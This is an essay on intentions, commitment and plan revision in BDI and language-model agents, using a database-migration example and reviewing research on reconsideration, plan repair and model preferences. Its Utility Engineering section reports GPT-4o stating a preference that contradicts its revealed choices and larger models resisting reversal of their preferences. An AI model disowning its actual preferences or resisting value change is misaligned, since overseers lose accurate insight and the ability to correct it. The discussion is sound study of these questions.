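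"BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice" describes an idealized interpreter, a general loop for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. In each cycle, the program reads the latest events, generates options, deliberates and adds the selected options to its intentions. If an intention calls for a basic action now, the program performs it. It then takes in any new events and drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible. The loop follows BDI theory closely, but no computer can run it in full, because the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions would have to include all their logical consequences.

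The working systems are much simpler than the logic. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) dates from the mid-1980s, before the logic, and was succeeded by dMARS. In the simplified version that Rao and Georgeff describe, the program stores only plain facts about the present, without any "or" or "if". Programmers write its plans beforehand. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of such plans. For example, the bottom plan might be to move the customer table, the next to forward edits, and the top one, which the agent is now carrying out, to install the forwarding. When the agent finishes the top plan, it removes that plan from the stack and returns to the one below.

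A stack keeps the agent on its task and preserves the link between means and ends, but it leaves out much of the logic. Suppose the agent intends to copy the invoices on Saturday night and learns that the server will be off all weekend. A program that represents only the present can store the notice as a fact, but it won't detect the conflict with the intention unless a programmer anticipated the case. The logics, by contrast, require every agent's beliefs and intentions to be consistent.

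Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system that was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time, including one for each arriving aircraft. One agent worked out the landing sequence and then committed to it single-mindedly, keeping it until all the aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed that the next aircraft could meet its assigned time. It didn't work out a new sequence just because the wind changed. The program therefore kept the commitment rule from the logic, but the programmers did part of the deliberation in advance, at least for the aircraft agents. An aircraft can reach the runway at a given time in many ways, and the programmers put only the most fuel-efficient routes into the plans.

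AgentSpeak, a programming language from the same tradition, doesn't enforce even the commitment rule. It lets an agent drop a whole intention when one way of pursuing it fails, whereas a single-minded agent would keep the intention as long as it believed another way might work.

### Intentions as entries in a database

In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), the computer scientist Yoav Shoham started from what a program needs and imagined a planner that posts its decisions to a database. Each entry is an action and the time the agent intends to do it. A second database holds the agent's beliefs. The logic has to describe only how the two databases stay consistent as new beliefs and decisions arrive.

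The main requirements are that the agent can't intend two actions for the same moment, and that if it intends an action, it must believe the action's effects will follow and must not believe its preconditions will fail. It doesn't have to believe the preconditions will hold, because it may not have planned how to bring them about yet. For example, if the migrating agent intends to copy the invoices on day nine, it can believe they will be in place on day ten before it has decided how to convert the dates.

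This addresses how plans affect beliefs, which Bratman and colleagues had mostly set aside. It also shows why a program has to distinguish beliefs that depend on its intentions from beliefs that don't. The agent believes that the old server is slow regardless of its plans, but it believes that the invoices will be in place on day ten only because it intends to copy them. If it drops the intention and keeps the belief, it may tell the second agent to rely on data that no one will move. Shoham, Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit worked out rules for revising the two databases.

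A database of this kind is much closer to something an engineer could build than a set of branching worlds is, because it leaves a good deal to the planner. It contains no desires and doesn't record why the agent adopted an intention. If the agent intends to make two copies and the disk has room for only one, the agent must drop one intention, but consistency doesn't determine which. In its basic form the database is also a flat list, with no record that converting the dates was only a means to moving the invoices. If the firm cancels the move, the conversion may stay on the list.

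### A plan in the context window

A language-model agent seems to handle what gave the older programs the most trouble. Nobody has to write its plan library, because the model can produce a recipe for copying a table when it needs one. It can also infer from a notice about a weekend outage that the outage rules out copying the table on Saturday night. But a simple agent of this kind has no separate filter or deliberation process. The plan, the new options and everything else go into the context together, and a single run of the model has to propose options, exclude some and choose among the rest.

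Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, traced which older mechanisms have reappeared in current agents. They compared ten older architectures, including BDI, with eight families of general agent software and 42 more specialised systems, with a cut-off in late July 2026. They graded each match by depth. In the shallowest matches, a system merely has a part based on a similar idea or given a similar name. In deeper matches, the system stores the relevant state, and at the next level a trigger makes the software act on that state automatically. In the deepest matches, the results also change how the mechanism works in future.

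Several mechanisms, including managing memory, learning from failed attempts and reusing skills, reach the deepest grade in at least one system. Commitment to intentions reaches only the grade of automatic control. Fan and Lan use a stored intention record as their example of the grade below that, so in their scheme recording an intention isn't enough to control anything.

Fan and Lan's clearest case of a missing intention is Devil's Advocate, a 2024 design for revising plans. Before each step, the model considers how the step might go wrong. Afterwards, it checks whether the result fits the plan, and it can backtrack and try another route. Evidence therefore changes what the agent does next, but Fan and Lan found no lasting record of the intention that controls the agent's later steps, and no explicit rules for when to continue, suspend or abandon the intention.

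Some designs do store intentions explicitly. Some hybrids put a language model inside a conventional BDI program, which holds and controls the beliefs, goals and plans. One such hybrid plays a child in conversations that train helpline volunteers. The Cognitive Control Architecture, a security design, stores the intended course of action as a graph and triggers an adjudicator when the agent departs from it. These designs work in particular domains, and Fan and Lan found no general-purpose version among the systems they reviewed that also covers suspending, delegating and abandoning a commitment. Their grades are provisional because a single coder assigned them, and their search wasn't exhaustive.

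The example of the customer's name shows how a written plan differs from a commitment. Suppose the migrating agent's plan file includes the line "keep the name in one field, because the other agent relies on it", and on day eight the model proposes splitting the name in two. If the line is in the context, it may well prevent the change, since models often follow their notes. But it works only by influencing what the model writes next. The model might overlook the line, read it as applying only to the old database, or rewrite the file. As Fan and Lan point out, what a plan in ordinary language means depends on how a later run of the model interprets it.

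Now suppose the harness, the ordinary program around the model, keeps the same commitment as a record that the model can't edit. The record lists the condition, the reason for it and the events that would release the agent from it, such as a message from the second agent agreeing to the change. The harness checks every change to the table's structure against this record before carrying it out. When the model proposes the split, the harness blocks it and reports what would have to happen first. The model still proposes and interprets, but its proposal alone can't end the commitment.

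Many harnesses save a checkpoint from which an interrupted agent can resume, and some let one agent hand a task to another. Saving more of the agent's state would not be enough to specify an intention. Fan and Lan argue that a handoff is a commitment in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) sense only if the software also records why the task is still active and what would justify dropping it.

The line in the plan file can still function as an intention if the model consistently sticks to it. The record in the harness makes this behaviour more reliable and lets an engineer see what the agent has committed to without running the model.

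A strict record also has drawbacks. A program can easily check whether a change splits a field, but it can't so easily check whether a change will confuse the staff, so a filter of this kind will be leaky in the sense that Bratman and colleagues described. The record can also stay in force after the reason for it has gone. If the second agent has rewritten its software to accept two fields but nobody has sent the message, the harness will go on refusing a harmless change, whereas a model reading the note might have inferred that the restriction was no longer needed.

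Fan and Lan propose testing the idea by giving an agent a persistent intention record and a separate program that decides when the agent may continue, suspend, change its method or give up. They would count the design as a failure if the agent's commitments became outdated, or if it stopped too early or kept switching back and forth. They haven't yet run the experiment.

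## When should an agent reopen, repair or drop a plan?

While the migrating agent works, it keeps learning things that bear on its plan. A faster copying tool turns up on day five, the old server slows down on day six, and the second agent reports on day seven that it is running late. Suppose the migrating agent's preferences stay the same, and only the world or its information about the world changes. (An agent whose preferences shift, as they do under temptation, has a different problem.) It still has to decide which of these developments are worth thinking about.

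The IRMA design handles this decision with a filter override, which lets the agent deliberate about an option that conflicts with its plans. As Cariani stresses, an override only reopens the question, so the agent may compare the new tool with its current method and carry on as before.

The override must take less computation than the deliberation it might trigger, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. But a quick test uses only part of the relevant information, so it will sometimes be wrong. If it always predicted the agent's decision correctly, the agent could follow the test and never deliberate.

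Some of these errors waste time, as when the agent spends an hour comparing copying tools and then keeps its original plan. Others cause the agent to miss opportunities, such as a tool that would have saved three days. A more sensitive test catches more of these opportunities but also wastes more time. How sensitive it should be depends on how long deliberation takes and how quickly the world changes.

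### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for studying this trade-off. Tileworld is a grid containing obstacles, tiles and holes. Each hole is worth points, which the agent earns by pushing tiles into it until it is full. New holes appear at random, so a better target may turn up when the agent is already heading for another. The grid is an abstract version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

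Their agent used a version of IRMA. To choose a hole, it could simply take the one with the highest score, or it could estimate the "likely value" of each hole *h* from its own position *a* and the positions of the nearest tiles *t*:

$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_i 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Suppose one hole is worth 12 points, lies four steps away and needs one tile, which is a step from the hole. Its likely value is 12 divided by 6, or 2. Another hole is worth 20 points but lies ten steps away, and its tile is five steps from it, so its likely value is 1. An agent that looked only at the scores would choose the second hole, even though its likely value is lower.

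The filter override used only the scores, reopening the choice if a new hole was worth more than the current target by a fixed margin. With a margin of 5 and a target worth 12, the agent would ignore a new hole worth 15 but would deliberate about one worth 18. This takes slightly less computation than calculating likely values. Pollack and Ringuette noted that an agent may not need a separate filter if its deliberation is extremely simple.

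Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, replaced the override with a schedule for reconsidering plans. In their variant of Tileworld, a cautious agent deliberated at every clock tick, a bold agent deliberated again only after finishing with its current hole, and a third type reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time deliberating only to reach the same answers. The cautious agents did best when the world changed very fast. By the time a bold agent reaches its target in such a world, newer holes may have made the trip a poor choice.

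So the right degree of commitment depends on the surroundings, and one agent may need different degrees for different parts of its plan. The migrating agent could check the old server's free disk space every few minutes, since staff are constantly adding files, but go days without reconsidering the order of the tables.

Cariani thinks a timetable is a poor basis for reconsidering, because what matters is whether anything relevant has changed. (He would prefer to call the bold agents stubborn, since changing one's plans can also be bold.) He finds the points margin more promising but too closely tied to one task. Suppose a Tileworld agent has 95 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a distant hole worth 10 when a hole worth 5 opens right beside it. Filling the new hole would take the agent to 100 at once, but the override compares only points, so the agent continues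 to the distant one.

### Is it worth thinking again?

In the early 2000s, Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons treated deliberation as an action with its own value. Their agent compares the expected value of deliberating again with that of continuing. Calculating these values exactly would take too long, so the agent must estimate them.

Cariani describes the simpler of two designs that they developed for Tileworld. The agent takes its average distance from all the locations on the grid and divides it by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is larger than the distance to its intended hole, it carries on. Suppose the intended hole is four steps away and the average distance is six. With one new hole the result is 6, so the agent continues. With two new holes it is 3, so the agent deliberates again. An agent at the edge of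 the grid will reconsider less readily, because most places are far away. (The other design uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions under uncertainty.)

Cariani objects that the formula leaves out a lot, including how much the holes are worth. He also doubts that it counts as reasoning about reasoning, since the agent only runs a rough test on its surroundings. The second objection seems less serious, because an override that is meant to take little computation should be a rough test. The bigger limitation is that the formula works only in Tileworld, so it can't help an agent decide whether to look into a copying tool.

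A general rule might compare the overall desirability of the new option with that of the current plan. Cariani rejects this because working out how desirable an option is overall makes up most of deliberation, so the override would save almost nothing. He proposes that the agent should compare options on single factors that it already knows or can estimate almost for free. It reopens the question if the alternative is much better on at least one of them:

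$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i$$

Here *d* is the score on factor *i*, and τ is the margin required for that factor. The agent compares the new option only with its current answer to the same question. For example, it compares a bulk copying tool with its current way of copying, not with the order of the tables.

Suppose the migrating agent expects to need another 30 hours of copying, and a new tool would take 10, according to its description. If the margin for time is 12 hours, the 20-hour saving is enough for the agent to deliberate about the tool. It may then reject the tool after finding that it can't resume after a fault. The override still worked correctly, since it only had to pick out an option that might be worth a closer look.

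Cariani's rule meets the limit on computation and isn't tied to one task, but it never triggers for an option that is only slightly better in every respect, even if that option is the best overall. It also triggers every time for a very fast tool that is otherwise useless. Someone has to choose the factors and the margins. Cariani suggests that an agent could take the factors from a rough model of its own preferences, even if it deliberates in some other way. This might suit a language model, whose preferences nobody has written down as a formula. Cariani hasn't tested the rule against competing rules and calls for simulations to do so.

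### Patching a plan or starting afresh

When an agent finds that its plan no longer works, it can repair the broken part and keep the rest, or make a new plan from its current situation. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two approaches in *Plan stability*. They called the new plan's similarity to the old one "stability", a term that Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, trace to an analogy with control theory. Fox and colleagues' repair program, built on an existing planner called LPG, preserved more of the old plan than replanning did and could also produce the new plan more efficiently.

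Repair can change a plan far less than replanning does. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, reports that in one test domain, DriverLog-Time, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. However, according to Tewari, Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler had already proved that reusing a plan is no easier than planning from scratch in the worst case, and that changing the plan as little as possible can be harder.

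Tewari offers a theory of when each response is best. In his model, a plan is a set of actions, some of which depend on others. If an action fails, the agent must at least recheck that action and everything that depends on it. The depth of the damage, *d*, is the fraction of the remaining plan that must be rechecked.

Suppose the migrating agent has ten steps left for the invoices, and each depends on the one before. Step 5, converting the dates, fails because the firm has withdrawn the conversion tool. Steps 5 to 10 need rechecking, which is six of the ten, so *d* is 0.6. Suppose also that repairing the plan takes 6*d* units of time and computing, and that the patched plan is worse than the best new plan by 2*d* on the same scale. The total for repair is 8*d*, or 4.8. Making the new plan takes 4 units, so the agent should replan. With these figures, repair is better only if *d* is below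 0.5.

This leaves out the other people and agents who rely on the plan. The second agent has arranged its work around the existing steps, and someone at the firm has approved them. Tewari therefore adds a penalty, which he calls the stability price, for every action that a revision changes. Suppose the stability price is 0.5, repair changes 2*d* actions, and replanning changes 7.

| | Repair (*d* = 0.6) | Replan |
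|---|---|---|
| Making the revision | 3.6 | 4 |
| Loss of quality | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total without the stability price | 4.8 | 4 |
| Charge for changed actions | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Total with the stability price | 5.4 | 7.5 |

Repair is now the better choice even though it produces a worse plan. This holds as long as 9*d* is less than 7.5, so the threshold for *d* has risen to about 0.83. The agent would repair the plan if step 3 broke but replan if step 2 did. In this example, a penalty of only about 0.14 per changed action makes repair the better choice after step 5 breaks. With a penalty above 0.8, repair is better than replanning however deep the damage is.

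The agent can also give up, such as by handing the problem back to the firm. Suppose the best new plan would be worth 10 before deductions and handing the job back would be worth 5. Without the stability penalty, replanning leaves 6, so the agent should replan. With it, repair leaves 4.6 and replanning leaves 2.5, so the agent should hand the job back. The damage is the same in both cases, but a revision would cause more trouble for everyone else in the second.

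A plan is also easier to repair when its actions form separate chains. If one randomly chosen action fails in a chain of ten, the agent has to recheck 5.5 actions on average. If the same ten actions form two independent chains of five, the average falls to 3. Moving customers and invoices separately would therefore make the migration easier to repair. These averages assume the worst case. If the agent can find another tool that converts the dates in exactly the same way, it may need to change only step 5.

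Measuring the damage takes work, so the agent faces the problem of the filter override again. Suppose, ignoring the stability price, that *d* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Replanning takes 4 units of work, and repair also takes 4 on average. If the agent measures the damage first, it can repair in the mild case for 1.6 units and replan in the severe case for 4, an average of 2.8. Measuring is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 1.2 units. But if the damage is always deeper than 0.5, the agent will replan whatever it finds, so it should skip the measurement.

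Tewari also considers repeated disruptions. If every revision uses resources, it can be best for an agent to continue with a somewhat degraded plan that it would never choose afresh. He assumes that each repair also makes the plan harder to work with, as patches do to software, so after several repairs the agent may do better to rebuild it.

These results depend on the model's assumptions that repair takes more resources and gives worse results as the damage deepens, and that it never changes more of the plan than replanning does. Tewari checked the mathematics on thousands of simulated cases, but he didn't fit the model to data or run new experiments on agents. He works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

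The best available comparison with real agents is a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, which Tewari summarises. They disrupted the itineraries of travel-planning agents and compared full replanning, layered repair and local editing. Repair methods kept 86% to 92% of the itinerary, against 57% to 65% for replanning. Layered repair had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in every condition but one. Replanning did better when several disruptions occurred together and the strongest language model did the planning. This fits the idea of a threshold, since the damage was deep and the planner was good. But Tewari placed the benchmark's results on his chart by judgement, so the match is only qualitative.

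### When the user changes the request

A plan can also become outdated because the user now wants something different. The agent may still aim to do what the user asks, but some of the work it has done no longer serves that aim.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", the agent can keep all three results. If the user drops the request for somewhere fancy, the agent can remove the rating filter and adjust the ranking it was about to make. But if the user now wants to be near the airport, the location filter is out of date, and so is the list of highly rated hotels based on it.

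The agent must therefore keep, patch or discard each saved result. Chowdhury bases the rules on belief revision, a theory Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in 1985 to describe how to change beliefs when new information conflicts with them. The revised plan must meet the new request, contain no contradictions and reuse only results that are still valid. It must also leave alone any self-contained part that doesn't depend on what changed, and use as few resources as possible.

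Chowdhury tested several policies on 1,080 travel-planning cases from the CostBench benchmark. Agents that ignored the change answered the old request every time. Agents that kept every saved result were right in only 67% of cases. Starting again always gave a correct answer, at an average cost of 119.15. A program that applied the keep, patch or discard rules was also always correct, and its average cost was 43% lower, at 67.95.

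The language model GPT-4o did much worse when it had to apply the same rules one result at a time. It never kept an outdated result in these cases, but it threw away so many usable ones that it achieved only 44% of the possible savings. Chowdhury then asked the model only what kind of change the user had made, and an ordinary program worked out the consequences for each saved result. This arrangement achieved all the possible savings when the user's words followed a template and 90% when they were paraphrased.

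The hotel example shows why judging each result separately fails. Someone who looks only at the rating filter will keep the result because the user still wants a high rating. They can tell it is out of date only if they know it came from the old location filter. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule limited to this local view can always avoid both reusing bad results and discarding good ones. Knowing about the earlier steps solves the problem in principle, but in a separate test on artificial plans, models with that information still made mistakes when they judged each step in turn.

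The single-question arrangement needs a complete record of which results rely on which parts of the request, and it can't undo an action such as a payment. Chowdhury used scripted changes of mind, which were judged by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are well behind those available in late 2026. Newer models may judge individual steps better, but the proof still applies to them if they see only one step at a time.

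In another of Chowdhury's tests, GPT-5 agents continued working after the request changed. Those that kept their earlier work and the full message history succeeded 11% of the time, no better than starting again. When agents kept the work but replaced the history with a statement of what was done and what remained, they succeeded 52% of the time. An outdated plan that stays in the context window may therefore hinder an agent even after the agent has dropped it.

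### If a new plan costs nothing

A language model can write a ten-step plan in seconds. Tewari's model implies that if replanning is free, the only reason to keep a plan is that others rely on it. Suppose that making a new plan in the invoice example costs 0 instead of 4. With no stability price, the agent should replan after any damage. With a stability price of 0.5, it should still repair the plan when *d* is below about 0.39, which is the case if step 8 breaks.

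The word "only" depends on assumptions that may not hold for language models. In Tewari's basic model, the new plan is the best one available, but a language model that replans from scratch might overlook a constraint that the old plan met. In an extension for unreliable planners, the risk of failure acts as an added penalty on replanning. An agent that plans badly therefore has reason to keep a decent plan even if nobody else has seen it. Tewari also acknowledges that small repairs might carry no penalty, in which case an agent working alone would lose nothing by fixing minor problems in its plan.

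Bratman's point about coordination applies to an agent's own later work as well as to its partners. A language-model agent that works in separate sessions relies on its notes much as a partner would. If one session rewrites the plan but leaves an outdated instruction in another file, the next session may follow it.

Bratman's other reason for planning was that thinking takes time, and fast planning does weaken that argument. If the migrating agent can redo its whole schedule in a few seconds, it gains little by refusing to reconsider it. But writing a plan is only part of deliberating. To choose between two ways of copying a large table, the agent may have to try both, which could take hours however fast the model is. Replanning can also waste work the agent has already done if it has to start again, as Chowdhury's tests show. And Cariani points out that for open-ended tasks, such as finishing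 a half-written script, there is no reason to expect deliberation to take little effort.

The people around the agent also have limited time. If the agent sends the firm a slightly better schedule every hour, someone has to read each one and decide whether to approve it. The agent may rate each change as an improvement because its measure leaves out the reader's time. Tewari recommends that designers penalize agents for changing their plans, and that they do so before planning requires fewer resources.

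Such a charge applies only when an agent revises a plan, so an agent that can reconsider with little computation could do so often and still revise rarely. In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) proposes a chat system that works partly this way. It can plan messages hours or days ahead, but it has to reconsider each one just before sending it. For example, it might plan to wish a user luck on the morning of an interview, then cancel the message if the user writes that the interview is off. Frequent checks make sense here because a check may take only one run of the model and the user will see any message that goes out. They would make less sense if each one required a trial copy of the invoices.

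## What does it take to weigh goals and not merely have them?

The rules for revising a plan all depend on weights that someone has already chosen. Cariani's override needs a margin for each factor, and Tewari's model needs a penalty for each changed action. A designer can supply these numbers, but a reflective planner partly decides what matters to it and how much.

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt compared two hypothetical drug addicts who both want the drug, also want to stay off it, and always give in to the craving. One hates giving in. He wants his desire to stay off the drug to be the one that moves him, and he struggles to make it so. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may plan cleverly to get the drug but never considers which of his desires should move him.

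The wanton lacks second-order volitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, and Frankfurt called it a volition when the agent wants a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. He imagined a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug, to understand it better, but doesn't want the craving to lead him to take it. The doctor therefore has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition.

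Frankfurt counted very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, and he thought adults sometimes act like them. But a wanton needn't be impulsive, and it can reason well about how to get what it wants. An AI agent could write an excellent plan for moving a database and still be a wanton.

### Why another desire isn't enough

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. If the unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, he has three desires where the wanton has two, and it isn't clear why the third should settle what he really wants. He might not care whether that desire is satisfied, and then he would be a wanton about his second-order desires. Adding a desire of a still higher order raises the same question.

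Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. He thought that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary. He also pointed out that if commitment can end the regress, the hierarchy of desires may be unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. When they deliberate, they usually ask what is worth doing and only rarely ask which of their desires they want to be moved by.

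Watson instead distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet give doing so no value at all, not even a slight value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, an agent's values are the ends and principles that it would set out, in a calm and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. He admitted that few people have anything so well worked out. This is a better description of the agent's standpoint, but a designer still needs to know what kind of state could keep that standpoint stable and apply it to each decision.

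### Policies that set the weights

Bratman proposes that weighing goals takes self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about how much weight a desire or consideration gets in one's deliberation. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) illustrates the idea with an academic department that is hiring. The department might decide that an applicant's research area will count heavily, that affirmative action will only break ties, and that rank won't count at all. Members of the committee may still feel drawn to a senior applicant, but the policy stops them from treating that attraction as a reason.

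This looks open to Watson's objection too, since a policy is one more state in the agent's head. Bratman's answer depends on what policies do over time. He follows John Locke in thinking that psychological ties between earlier and later stages of a life make someone the same person. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, it isn't enough for a state to last, since beliefs and desires can too. An intention refers to the agent who will later carry it out, much as a memory refers to the person who had the experience. A general policy ties many decisions together in this way. Bratman concludes that when such policies control the agent's desires, the agent is in control, without a further self inside who chooses between those desires.

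Policies also have to meet standards that desires don't. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, notes that they are subject to rational demands such as consistency. As with other intentions, someone who has two conflicting policies about how to weigh their goals needs to resolve the conflict. Bratman therefore requires that the policy in control not conflict with any other policy of the same kind. I think this is the stronger part of his answer to Watson, because it gives policies a different role from desires, not just a longer life.

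Suppose that skipping a check during the migration would save the agent an hour but carries a one-in-ten chance of causing five hours of repairs, or half an hour on average. On day eight the agent has just repaired the damaged surnames, and it treats an hour of repairs as five times as bad as an hour of delay. The expected repairs then count as two and a half hours of delay, more than the hour saved, so it runs the check. On day eleven the newest message in its context is a manager's complaint about the deadline. It now treats an hour of repairs as no worse than an hour of delay, so it skips an identical check. The agent weighed speed against safety both times, but the most recent event determined the weights.

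An agent with a policy might always count an hour of repairs as three hours of delay. Skipping the check then counts as an hour and a half of delay and running it counts as one hour, so the agent runs it on both days. The same policy would favour skipping the check if it took two hours. If checks stopped finding faults, the agent could lower its estimate of the risk without changing the three-to-one weight.

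A programmer could produce the same behaviour by writing the number three into the code, but that would be the programmer's policy. A self-governing policy is a kind of intention, so the agent has to keep to it by default but be able to reassess it. For example, the agent might decide that three is too high after the firm explains that it will lose a licence if the move is late.

### When the policies run out

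Millgram doubts that a single, consistent pattern of goals and policies is the right model for creatures like us. He uses Bratman's theory as the best version of a view he thinks most philosophers of action share.

He first questions the step from "this policy holds me together over time" to "this policy speaks for me". A cover holds a book together, but the words on it may not match what is inside. Someone might also spend years elaborating a policy for giving away a fortune they are sure they will never have. The daydream would be a lasting part of them, but it still wouldn't represent where they stand.

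Millgram's main objection is about surprise. People specialise in a job or a social role, learn its standards, and sometimes have to leave it for reasons they couldn't have foreseen. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s whose policies are to trust his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of career decisions. The supervisor tells him things will improve. All his policies favour staying, and none specifies when to stop relying on the others. If he drops them and flees, he is thinking for himself, perhaps more than ever. But he isn't following a self-governing policy, so Bratman's theory doesn't explain what makes the decision his own.

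Millgram argues that a better policy, such as stopping to think in an emergency, would not help the professor, because he would need to recognise the emergency, and no one can prepare a useful rule for circumstances they can't imagine. Millgram compares the search for a policy that covers everything with the rule-based AI of the 1980s, which researchers eventually gave up.

In Bratman's defence, he presents his theory as one model of self-government and allows that there may be others, as Millgram acknowledges. He also lets agents revise their policies one at a time in the light of the rest. His later work suggests a further reply, though he doesn't direct it at Millgram. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If the young man decides to stay and then changes his mind, he breaks the continuity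 of his plans at one level, but he may keep a more general plan to give loyalty proper weight. The professor might likewise keep a general commitment to protecting his family while he gives up his rules about careers and rumours.

This helps only if the general commitment can guide him. "Protect your family" doesn't settle whether the rumours are true, and his policy of ignoring rumours keeps him from finding out. So Millgram seems right that an agent also needs to notice trouble that its policies don't cover. He suggests that boredom and frustration help people notice it. But he grants that policies work well within a stable role, and most jobs that firms give AI agents are meant to be stable.

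The migration could still surprise the agent. Suppose its policy defines safety as not losing records, and on day nine it discovers that an intruder is copying customer records out of the old database. Keeping both databases running is safe under the policy but lets the intruder continue. A good agent would see that this definition of safety was too narrow and alert the firm. Unlike the professor, it doesn't have to find new standards alone, and the firm may not want an agent that discards its policies whenever it judges them obsolete. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that people may have several structures of agency, each with a different role. This seems a reasonable aim for a machine too, with policies for the trade-offs it can expect and some other way of noticing when those policies no longer fit.

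### What would count as evidence?

A researcher can't observe a policy directly, but several kinds of behaviour might suggest one. These are easy to confuse with each other, and a wanton could show most of them.

| Evidence | Example from the migration | Could a wanton show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices | The agent prefers a check to an hour saved, an hour saved to tidier logs, and a check to tidier logs | Yes |
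| Stable choices across wordings | It chooses the same way whether the question mentions "skipping a check" or "saving an hour" | Yes, if its desires are steady |
| Stated endorsement | It writes that safety should count for more than speed | Yes, if the statement has no effect on what it does |
| Endorsement that changes later conduct | It concludes that it gave the deadline too much weight, and runs the next check under the same pressure | Not easily |

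Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested on a large scale how consistently language models choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

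To see whether one ranking could explain a model's choices, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

$$\text{Prob}(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *d* is the difference between the two average utilities, scaled by how much the utilities vary, and Φ converts *d* into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

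This fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had cyclic preferences less often, where a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each choice. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as decision theory recommends.

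These good results on consistency make it hard to dismiss the models' preferences as noise, but they don't show whether a model weighs its goals in Frankfurt's or Bratman's sense. Watson contrasted two pictures of reason. In the one he associates with David Hume, reason works out the consequences of values the agent already has. In the one he takes from Plato, reason also determines what has value. Mazeika and colleagues tested the kind of calculation in Hume's picture, and a clever wanton could get a perfect score on their tests.

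They provide less evidence about stability across wordings. Larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison, but the basic variation was the order of the two options. Pooling answers across the two orders also makes some results hard to interpret. A model that always answered "A" would appear to choose each outcome half the time, and the method would record this as indifference. The migrating agent would face a harder test, because a manager and an auditor would describe the same skipped check in very different terms.

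### When a model disowns its preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also found a gap between choices and stated endorsement. They estimated how GPT-4o trades one good against another by fitting a curve to its utility for *N* units of each good *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The exchange rate is the ratio of the quantities at which two curves give the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny this preference if asked directly.

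They treat the choices as the model's real values and the denial as something that hides them. But the denial could be sincere, as it would be for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who disowns the desire that his choices reveal. The model could also have learned to produce the denial independently of its choices, or the forced-choice format could have created a preference that the model wouldn't act on elsewhere. Pairs of questions can't distinguish these possibilities. We would need to know whether the denial ever affects what the model does.

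One of their experiments comes surprisingly close to Frankfurt's subject. They described futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had flipped, and asked it to compare these futures with the ordinary outcomes. Larger models were less willing to accept reversals of their strong preferences. So the models have something like second-order desires, at least in their answers. But each imagined reversal simply took its place in the same ranking as the kayak, which is almost exactly what Watson complained about. (Mazeika and colleagues say that the result doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.)

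The study also included open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is still only evidence of consistency, in this case between their pairwise choices and their open answers, and naming a painting differs from acting under pressure. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Given the trend with scale, newer ones may well be more coherent, but that wouldn't make them more reflective.

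### From endorsement to conduct

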